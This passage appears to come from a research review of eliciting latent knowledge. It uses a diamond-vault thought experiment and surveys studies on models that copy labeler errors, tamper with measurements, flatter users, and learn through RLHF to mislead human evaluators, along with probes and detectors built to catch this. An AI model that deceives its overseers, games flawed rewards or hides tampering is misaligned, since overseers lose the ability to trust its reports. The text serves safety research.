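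Suppose a floor sensor is added that trips in 80 percent of thefts, whether or not the thieves fake the film, and on 1 percent of days without a theft. If it trips, the probability that no theft occurred falls to about 17 percent. A system that took the label as a fact would have no basis for changing its answer. The calculation depends on knowing that labelers miss a quarter of thefts, which the predictor might learn from thefts that people discover later.

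### What the Scientist AI argument proves

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which consists of the probabilities that follow from a prior P₀ after conditioning on the dataset Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero for this posterior and positive for every other predictor. They call a predictor "honest" if it approximates the posterior and does not choose answers for their effects. An honest predictor can therefore be wrong if its data or prior are poor. They also rule out training that rewards or selects a predictor for the consequences of its answers, including reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes.

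The data requirements are also demanding. At least one causal model that the prior allows must be correct, and future events must follow the same mechanisms as past ones. As the dataset grows, it must come to contain all the information about the causal model that observable facts could provide. The data must not have been selected to steer the predictor. Every training record must be contextualized, so developers cannot start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues still think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence.

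Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm for it. In the vault example, an algorithm would have to classify "the diamond was on the pedestal at noon" as either a measurement or someone's interpretation of the film. If it classified the statement as a measurement and a theft had been hidden, the dataset would record as fact that the diamond was there. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend data-quality checks, but a good fake would produce the same error every time and might well pass those checks.

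Several of the accuracy results follow from an assumption that the trained predictor approaches the posterior on the questions users ask. One is that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For instance, the predictor would seldom give a statement more than 95 percent probability when the posterior gives it less than 90. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumption already supplies most of the result.

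They also assume that statements keep their intended meanings, and they support this with informal arguments, mainly about compression. One fact about a chemical compound can explain what many sources say about it, as well as measurements, translations and contradictions, so a predictor that gave the statement some other meaning would need a longer explanation. This is persuasive for facts that leave many independent traces. In the vault example, though, what the image shows explains the labels better than the diamond's presence does, and what the image shows is also a fact. A predictor that favors short explanations could therefore choose a factual one and still connect "the diamond is present" to the image instead of the diamond.

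Their safety theorem concerns a predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the risk of a specified harm too much. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it this way would still raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit. The theorem states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with similar loss. C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in 1,000. Nobody can calculate either number in practice, and the theorem assumes C is finite.

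Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence. The human simulator's errors on hidden thefts are not independent, because they all come from a single rule, "trust the film". Training might also favor such a rule because it predicts what people write.

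The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. If misleading evidence makes the posterior wrong about a theft, a predictor with the same error does not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

### Whether the impossibility theorems apply

Friedl and colleagues claimed that their results extend to Scientist AI, citing a 2025 description of the design. The requirements in the 2026 Scientist AI paper make this claim easier to check, and under those requirements it is only partly right. (Ward is an author of both the Friedl paper and the 2026 paper.)

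Theorem 5.1, on labelers who make predictable mistakes, assumes that the system scores a point for matching the labeler's verdict. The Scientist AI predictor should match that verdict only when asked what the labeler wrote. When it is asked about the diamond, the label is only evidence, so the theorem's assumption fails. The assumption would hold again if contextualization recorded the labels as facts.

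Theorem 5.2 applies only if the training strategy is indifferent between equally capable agents, and an objective with a unique minimum is not indifferent. If the posterior probability of a hidden theft is 83 percent and a simulator assigns it zero, the simulator has a higher loss than a predictor that matches the posterior, even if the simulator predicts every label correctly. Friedl and colleagues' conclusion therefore does not cover the ideal version of Scientist AI. It could still cover a real version whose training stopped short of the minimum, if developers could not tell which of several nearly optimal predictors training would produce.

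The papers also define honesty differently. Friedl and colleagues compare an answer with the system's own probabilities, whereas the Scientist AI definition compares it with a posterior outside the network. Bengio and colleagues concede that hidden layers could contain conclusions that never reach the output, and they describe the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as only partially mitigated.

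Even an exact posterior may rely on a faulty interpretation of "the diamond is present" as a description of the camera image. Suppose one causal model of the vault uses this interpretation and another uses the intended one. If the dataset contains only quiet days and thefts visible on camera, both models predict the same labels, so the data leave their prior odds unchanged.

Suppose other evidence convinces the predictor that the film is fake and the diamond is gone. If the two models have equal prior odds, the predictor gives "the diamond is present" a probability of 50 percent, which should be low enough to worry the owner. But Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favors short descriptions. If the camera reading is ten bits shorter, that reading starts with odds of 1,024 to 1, and the predictor answers 99.9 percent. This answer matches the posterior, so the predictor's loss is zero.

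Records of opened vaults would distinguish the diamond reading from the image reading, and the data requirement includes such evidence in the long run. A prior favoring short descriptions would then help, because a reading that refers to the diamond in checked cases and the image in all others takes more bits to describe than one that always refers to the diamond. The prior would help less against the stronger simulator's reading, "what a careful person would conclude from all the evidence", which is simple and fits everything people can check. The assumption that statements keep their intended meanings is supposed to exclude this reading too, but nobody has yet tested that assumption in a working system.

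### Telling the model who is judging

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris and colleagues propose a method that developers can already try. Developers describe the evaluator in each training prompt, rather than estimating a labeler's reliability from the labels as Dawid and Skene do. After training, they describe an ideal evaluator instead. This is meant to teach the model to connect flaws in the feedback with flaws in the evaluator, so that it stops reproducing those flaws when the description changes.

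One experiment used only biased training data. Harris and colleagues generated 3,240 pairs of political prompts, with responses written from one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, with each response's position labeled in the prompt. They also trained a baseline without labels and a control with randomly assigned labels. They then tested all three models on 1,350 new pairs with the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training.

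An automated grader judged 64.8 percent of the labeled model's responses even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent for the baseline and 49.4 percent for the control. The control's score shows that extra words in the prompt were not enough to produce the gain. The original model scored 82.0 percent before any of this training, so the method recovered a little under half of the even-handedness that the biased data had removed. The grader came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training responses, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as directional.

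The other experiment tested *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users to please them. A user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether it was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s was the evaluator's "suggestibility". In training, the prompt stated the value of s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. At test time, the prompt stated that s was zero.

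If the training values were spread evenly, s averaged 1, so a model without access to s would get the same average reward for agreeing with a wrong answer as for correcting it. Stating the value lets the model choose the response with the higher reward, which is correcting the user whenever s is below 1.

| Training | Wrongly accepted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
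| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs. With correct labels, the model learned to respond strongly to the label in six runs and stayed as sycophantic as before in the other three.

The experiments show that a model can learn to respond to a description of its evaluator and sometimes generalize to descriptions it has not seen. They are weaker evidence about latent knowledge, because the developers could check every sum and knew exactly how each evaluator was flawed. For evaluators with s below 1, the training also already rewarded the right answer. The vault's owner cannot write "this labeler misses attacks on the camera's transistors" into a prompt without already knowing about the attacks.

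### Overseers better than any in training

Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest had proposed a similar approach, using a series of increasingly careful overseers, H(1), H(2) and so on, whose judgments eventually become correct. Developers would train a model on the judgments of the first N overseers and hope that it generalized to the truth.

In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, a model learns to imitate some later overseer H(M), who is better than any overseer in training but still misses some kinds of tampering. If imitating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating, nothing in training favors the translator.

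Tagging each judgment with its overseer's number makes this harder. A model that always imitated H(M) would fail to reproduce the earlier overseers' mistakes, so learning how the judgments change with the number would fit the data better. Evaluation-conditioned training uses similar tags, with words or percentages instead of the overseer's number. But the Alignment Research Center expects the simplest solution to be a model of how the training data arose, given the tag. Such a model might behave badly if it received a tag that this process could never have produced, or it might treat the tag as an accident.

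Harris and colleagues' results somewhat weaken this worry, since "UNBIASED" and a suggestibility of zero were both new to the models and usually improved their behavior. One likely reason is that a language model has already learned what these words mean, whereas an arbitrary index has no meaning outside the training data. Harris and colleagues also find hope in weak-to-strong experiments, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoids some of the weaker model's errors.

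Still, knowing the words "ideal evaluator" may not be enough to make a model answer truthfully. Suppose H(1) glances at the film, H(2) studies it frame by frame, and H(3) also has the floor sensor's readings. Asked for a perfect overseer's verdict on the transistor attack, the model could answer "gone", as the translator would, or "present", as the stronger simulator would. Both ways of extending the series fit all the earlier judgments. Researchers would have to train the model with overseers who all share a blind spot, then test it on facts in that blind spot that the model knows and they can check, to learn which way it follows.

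## Experiments on whether trained answers copy labeler errors

To see whether a model follows the truth or its labeler, researchers need questions whose correct answers they know but keep out of training. They can then compare the model's answers with the correct ones and with the labeler's. Accuracy alone can mislead them. Suppose a labeler is right on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A model that repeats every label is right 70 percent of the time, but so is one that corrects all 300 mistakes and makes 300 new ones elsewhere. The two models differ most clearly on the 300 questions the labeler got wrong, where the first gets none right and the second gets them all.

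### Holding back one kind of question

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) describes an experiment of this kind. It uses a language model that has learned to predict English and French text without seeing many translations. In the setup, developers train the model to answer English questions about French sentences, but only questions about grammar and word meanings, which they can check in reference books. They have no way to judge tone, though the model must know something about it, since it uses tone to predict the next word. After training, the developers ask the model about tone, and bilingual speakers grade the answers.

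Questions about tone may simply be harder than questions about grammar, so Christiano suggests comparing two models on the same kind of question, one trained with those questions and one trained without them.

He guessed that training on questions about grammar and definitions would not be enough, and proposed also rewarding plausible answers to questions about tone. Someone who knows no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" does not answer the question of whether an author is angry or sad. Rewarding plausibility would rule out models that answer at random, but would leave both models that tell the truth and models that make up convincing answers. The experiment would show whether requiring accuracy on grammar and definitions is enough to favor truthful answers about tone.

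Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at maybe 50 percent. He did not expect models like GPT-3 to have learned to tell people what they want to hear, so success would not show that later models would avoid doing so. The experiment might also be too easy, because the training text probably contains honest answers about French but few convincing bluffs. A model that had learned a game such as StarCraft without training on any text about it would be a cleaner test.

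### Strong students with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran a related experiment at OpenAI with a small language model as the labeler. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by a factor of up to ten million. They answered 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, solved chess puzzles, and predicted which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred.

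Burns and colleagues also trained the larger model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. They then measured

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time and the ceiling is 90 percent, a student that reaches 78 percent has recovered 40 percent of the gap. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it, because it would also be right 70 percent of the time.

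On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess, students recovered over 40 percent when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. On the ChatGPT preferences, they usually recovered about 10 percent.

A student can beat its supervisor on yes-or-no questions only by disagreeing with more wrong labels than right ones, so these students did not purely imitate their supervisors, but they did repeat some mistakes. In the example, a student that repeated none of the 300 mistakes could agree with at most 700 labels. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student with 78 percent accuracy might match 680 of the correct labels and repeat 200 of the mistakes, for 88 percent agreement. Not every repeated mistake is copied, though, because two models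 that independently get a yes-or-no question wrong give the same answer.

Copying also increased during training. On the language tasks, stopping each run when the student was most accurate would have increased the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but knowing when to stop requires the correct answers. With unlimited data, a student trained only to match the labels should learn to match them perfectly.

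Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. They don't think this result is reassuring about human labelers, because their students were not specifically trained to predict small language models, whereas a model trained on human text is trained extensively to predict people.

They reduced the copying by adding a *confidence loss*, a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own prediction even when the label disagrees. For the largest students with the smallest supervisors, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In a few cases, the student was right more often than it agreed with its labels, which is hard to explain as imitation of the supervisor.

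However, the confidence loss strengthens whichever answer the student already leans towards, whether or not it is correct. In these tasks, that was usually the right answer. If a student leaned towards its prediction of the labeler's answer, the loss would strengthen that instead.

The students may also have seen similar questions, with good answers, in their original training text. To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to label photographs for DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 percent of the time. A classifier built on the larger DINO model reached 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones, so training on AlexNet's labels recovered 41.5 percent of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the 74.9 percent. The gain therefore does not depend on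 having seen the answers before. The experiment leaves open whether the student would avoid copying mistakes that it could easily predict.

### Mistakes a student can predict

Burns and colleagues tested this by varying the kind of mistakes the supervisor made while keeping its accuracy the same. They represented science questions as numerical features taken from a language model's activations. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of these features, while the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's judgments exactly. The student ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor.

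They then replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones. The features didn't predict these mistakes, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, so it filtered out the random mistakes but learned the systematic ones.

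The result fits Theorem 5.1 of Friedl and colleagues, which applies only to mistakes that a system can predict. It also means label accuracy is a poor predictor of what a student will learn. When Burns and colleagues gave wrong labels to the longest questions in a dataset, an easy pattern to learn, the student began copying the mistakes much sooner than it did with an ordinary weak supervisor. With random mistakes, the student often kept improving throughout training.

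The most extreme version added the weak supervisor's label to the end of every prompt, in wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Ordinary training then recovered an average of 0.2 percent of the gap, compared with around 20 percent without the added text. With the confidence loss, recovery fell from around 80 percent to 4.6 percent, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

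This experiment resembles the vault more closely than the main ones do, because the image in the vault reveals the label just as the added sentence does here. The students had the same pretrained knowledge as before and still learned to give the supervisor's answer once that answer was easy to find. The main results are therefore weak evidence that a model will report the truth when it can predict its labeler well.

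### Training only on easy questions

Developers could instead avoid labeling mistakes by training only on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that the model also answers harder ones correctly, which researchers call *easy-to-hard generalization*. The first strategy for the vault took this approach.

Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles that had difficulty ratings based on how often people solved them. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles of all ratings. Fine-tuning often improved performance on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher, but on puzzles rated 2,000 and above, the models did about as well as before or slightly worse.

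The language tasks had no human difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues rated each question by the size of the smallest model that reliably got it right. With the number of training questions fixed and every label correct, including harder questions usually improved accuracy. Large models trained only on easy questions still often did well. In a preliminary test that used GPT-4 to rank the questions by difficulty, training on the easiest 30 or 50 percent also worked well, but the rankings were noisy, so some hard questions may have been in the easy set.

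These results measure only accuracy. No label in the training set was wrong, so the model had no mistakes to copy. A model that fails a hard puzzle may be unable to solve it, or it may have learned to play the moves that solve easy puzzles. To distinguish a translator from a human simulator, researchers would need hard questions with a known wrong answer that people tend to give, and would have to count how often the model gave that answer.

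### Measurements that someone has faked

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built datasets with known wrong answers of this kind, using a set of automatic measurements as the labeler. In the dataset closest to the vault, each example is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" alter a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three checks then measure the shine and hardness of the list's contents and test whether its description contains the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and rewrite the other two checks, so that all three still indicate a diamond.

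The training set has 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40 percent of the untrusted programs, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In another 10 percent, they are all positive but the diamond is gone. Researchers may use the measurements from the untrusted programs, but not the truth about whether the diamond is there. Their methods must give real diamonds higher scores than fakes, and the benchmark reports how often they do so for a random pair of one real diamond and one fake. Guessing would achieve 0.5.

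Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter code model, Codegen, to predict the measurements. They then tried several ways to get the truth out of it:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering** trains a small classifier on the model's activations to recognize programs whose measurements contradict each other. The hope is that a robber who fools every check leaves similar signs inside the model to one who fools only some. This scored 0.93.
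- **Dirtiness probing** trains a classifier to separate trusted positive programs from untrusted ones, in the hope that the fakes look strangest. This scored 0.91.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning** retrains the model's overall verdict without the untrusted programs that have all-positive measurements, since those include the fakes. This scored 0.89. A simpler version that lacked part of the intended mechanism scored 0.90, so the method probably doesn't work for the reason its designers had in mind.

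Their other datasets were harder:

| Dataset | Model | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | What GPT-4 expects three audits to find | Probing for tampering did best, but far from perfectly |
| Texts rewritten according to a list of conditions | MPT, 7 billion | Whether the new text has certain properties | Probing for tampering beat simple methods, but by too little to match training on the truth |
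| Programs that may be faulty | Codegen, 2 billion | Whether the program passes its tests | No method clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning |

Contradictory measurements are good evidence of tampering in the diamond programs and the stories, but not in the other two datasets. An honest programmer's faulty function may pass some tests and fail others, so a classifier trained to recognize contradictions will learn to recognize ordinary faults.

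The scores on the diamond programs distinguish the truth from a prediction of the measurements, because the measurements are the same for real and fake diamonds. But they do not show whether the classifier detected the diamond or the tampering. To distinguish the two, the test set would have needed programs in which the diamond stayed in place but a check would have reported it even if it had not. Roger and colleagues left those programs out because they considered either kind of classifier useful. The scores also barely changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and common names with arbitrary letters, so the models were probably relying mostly on patterns in the generated programs rather than on their knowledge of Python.

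Roger and colleagues chose not to ask a chat model directly whether the diamond was there, because they expected its answers in the hard cases that matter to reflect whether people would think it was. They also used fixed datasets, so nothing in the experiment was trained to evade the classifiers.

### Answers that persuade their judges

Unlike the vault's labeler, people who rate chatbots usually see an answer before they judge it, so a system can gain approval by persuading them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, rate highly.

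Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models. A Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, while a DeepSeek model wrote programs. For the reading task, one reward predicted how people would judge such arguments, and another predicted the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

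People then judged the answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
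| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. On the reading task with judged arguments, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

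The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on them against 540 for the original model's and writing slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program. On the reading task, the original model often made up nonsensical evidence or contradicted itself, while the trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing.

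The evaluators' mistakes in this experiment were predictable enough for a model to learn. People who test programs on simple inputs miss faults that appear only on complicated ones, and the programming reward had the same weakness built in. When Wen and colleagues used the same procedure to reward correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

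So the training produced answers that track approval more than truth. It is less clear whether the models were dishonest, because a small model may learn which arguments succeed without working out which option is correct. Wen and colleagues tried a classifier on the models' activations. The same method detects faulty code almost perfectly in a model trained to write it on cue, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model. Either the model had no clear internal record that its answer was wrong, or the classifier was detecting the wrong feature of the activations.

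### Changing what the judge wants to hear

A more direct test changes the evaluator while keeping the question the same. In the arithmetic experiment from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the model trained with correct descriptions of its evaluator accepted few wrong sums when the evaluator was described as strict, and more as it was described as more lenient. The correct sums were the same throughout, so the change must have come from the description.

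This model accepted 47.4 percent of wrong sums before any of the training, almost the same share as after training without descriptions, so reward for agreement did not create its sycophancy. Inability to add is an unlikely explanation, because sums with one-digit numbers are easy for a model of this size.

More recent work covers a wider range of dishonest answers. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families, including cases where a model changes its answer to suit a user. For some examples, researchers first ask a question neutrally and treat the answer as the model's belief. They then pressure the model and check whether it contradicts that answer.

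This catches a model that adapts its answer to the situation, even if the original answer is false. But the human simulator in the vault would pass. During a hidden theft, it says "present" both when asked neutrally and when pressured, because its prediction of the labeler's belief hasn't changed. The neutral answer is a fair measure of the model's belief only if the model doesn't tend to answer neutral questions as a labeler would.

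Training can make models more honest, at least where researchers can recognize a lie. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a varied set of models that make statements they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and adding prompts that encourage honesty worked best. The success of general examples is encouraging because developers will not always know in advance what a model might lie about. But if trainers mistook some falsehoods for the truth, a model that has learned to stop saying what it believes to be false can still be wrong about which answers they would count as honest.

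## Experiments on reading truth from activations

A model that repeats its labeler's mistakes may still represent the truth in its activations. Researchers who found that representation could read it directly and ignore what the model outputs. Their usual tool is a *linear probe*. It takes a list of activations x from one layer, multiplies each by a weight, and converts the total into a probability:

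p(x) = σ(w · x + b).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones, without changing the model.

A probe, like a reporter, can fit correct labels by tracking either the truth or what the image shows. Suppose one of the predictor's activations is +1 when the diamond is present and −1 when it is gone, while another is +2 when the image shows a diamond and −2 when it doesn't. On quiet days and in open thefts, the two activations always have the same sign, so either one fits the labels. Standard training, which penalizes large weights, would give the second activation twice the weight of the first because it is twice as large. In a hidden theft, the diamond is gone but the image still shows it, so weights of 1 and 2 give 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3, and the probe outputs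 "present".

### Searching for consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read truth from a model's activations without using labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove the effect of that difference, the method subtracts the average activations for all "Yes" texts from those for each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

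It then trains a linear probe to minimize this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term penalizes outputs that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes outputs of 0.5 for both texts, which would avoid the first penalty. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give 0.

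Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, after a correction for favoring one answer, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent accuracy, while the probe rose slightly from 82.1 to 83.8. This is weak evidence that the model kept correct knowledge while giving false answers, because a prefix of correctly answered questions affected models in much the same way. The prefix may have confused UnifiedQA instead of leading it to imitate errors. Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie.

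The argument for the method was that few other features of a language model would be as consistent as truth. The labeler's belief is an obvious exception, because a probe that found it would also have a low loss.

### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is much more general. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Suppose a probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The first term of its loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, whatever h is.

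Their second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. Wherever such a probe's verdict differs from an arbitrary rule's, replacing both of its outputs with 1 minus their value reverses the verdict. The loss stays the same, once a slight asymmetry in its second term is corrected. So for any set of verdicts, every such probe has a counterpart that gives those verdicts and has the same loss.

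A linear probe may be unable to express most of these rules, and training may never find them. To see which rules training does find, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews that a probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent, and many probes perfectly separated the prompts by their final word.

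In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, which the researchers had also chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues mention a more mundane explanation, that the probe only detected whether the "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

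That explanation doesn't apply to a third experiment, because Alice doesn't state an opinion on the text being classified. Earlier examples in the prompt show her classifying texts by topic. She is always correct except when the topic is a company, which she gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Even here, the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's belief, since her answer is also the word that the model should predict next.

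Burns had suggested that truth-like features might be few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives the example of a model continuing "The best evidence that rutabegas are sentient is that...", which requires some ability to predict what else a person with that belief would think. Even a short list wouldn't help the vault's owner choose between the truth and the labeler's belief.

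The consistency requirement may also have contributed little to the original results, since a standard method that finds the direction in which activations vary most, without any consistency term, gives similar answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the hidden assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining feature is knowledge. In the vault example, that feature could just as easily be what the image shows.

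### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, returned to labeled probes, testing them on models trained to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 datasets. The labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematically wrong when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the "Bob" labels counted a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

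The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, a probe can fit the labels by finding either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, but on Bob's prompts these two answers can differ.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. Roger and colleagues scored their diamond programs the same way. They then calculated the performance gap recovered, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. Here the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, rather than the supervisor's accuracy, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts.

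In a harder test that also measured easy-to-hard generalization, Mallen and colleagues trained the methods on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75 percent of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent when trained on the same easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, which it can use because it needs no labels.

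Probes on middle layers usually kept giving correct answers on Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well on Alice's questions as at the best layer. Developers could apply this rule without knowing anything about Bob.

### Flagging unusual activations

Developers who can't recover the right answer might settle for a warning that the one they have is untrustworthy. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that needs no examples of untruthful answers. It learns how the outputs of the probes at every layer usually vary together on Alice's easy questions, then scores a new question by the *Mahalanobis distance* of its probe outputs from that pattern. This distance measures how unusual the combination of outputs is.

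Suppose the outputs at two layers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance from the center is then about 1.0 for outputs of 1 and 1, but about 4.5 for outputs of 1 and −1. The second pair is farther away because the two outputs rarely differ this much, even though each value is ordinary on its own. A model could produce this kind of difference if it works out the right answer in its middle layers and replaces it with Bob's answer in later ones.

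The best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95, meaning that they rated a random hard question from Bob's prompts as more unusual than one from Alice's 95 percent of the time. Bob's name alone probably doesn't explain this, because a detector that responded only to the name should have done equally well on every dataset. These detectors did worst, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, on three datasets where the models gave Bob and Alice similar answers. Those scores were still well above chance, so the name may explain part of the result.

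### Why a labeler's honest mistake is harder to find

Bob's mistakes are artificial in several ways that make the truth easier to extract with probes. The models learned most of what they know before anyone introduced Bob, and a small adjustment to their weights then taught them to answer differently when his name appears. They still had the knowledge, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts could extract the truth almost as well as it could from Alice's. The adjustment also rewarded correct answers to the same kinds of questions for Alice, which encouraged the models to keep computing them. In contrast, a reporter trained by the vault's labeler is never rewarded for telling the truth when it differs from what the labeler believes.

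The name also cues the model to make mistakes. A hidden theft provides no such cue, because it looks the same to the labeler as a day without a theft. This is a particular problem for anomaly detection, because a human simulator predicts the labeler's belief from the image in both cases. Its answer becomes false without any change in how it computes answers, so a detector that looks for such a change could find nothing.

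Bob's beliefs are also unusual. Few people think a sum is right when its first digit is one too high, so representing that belief would do little to help a model predict its training text before fine-tuning, whereas representing common human errors would help a lot. A probe trained on Alice's easy questions might therefore track what most people think rather than what is true, and it would still be much more accurate than Bob's answers.

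In one dataset, Bob's error is closer to one people ordinarily make. He treats a city as the capital of its region if it is the largest city there. But the models didn't learn it well. The floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so there was hardly any gap to recover, and the scores are too noisy to use. The prompts also ask "Does Bob think that" a city is the capital, so Bob's answer is arguably an honest report of what he thinks.

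### Representations of other people's beliefs

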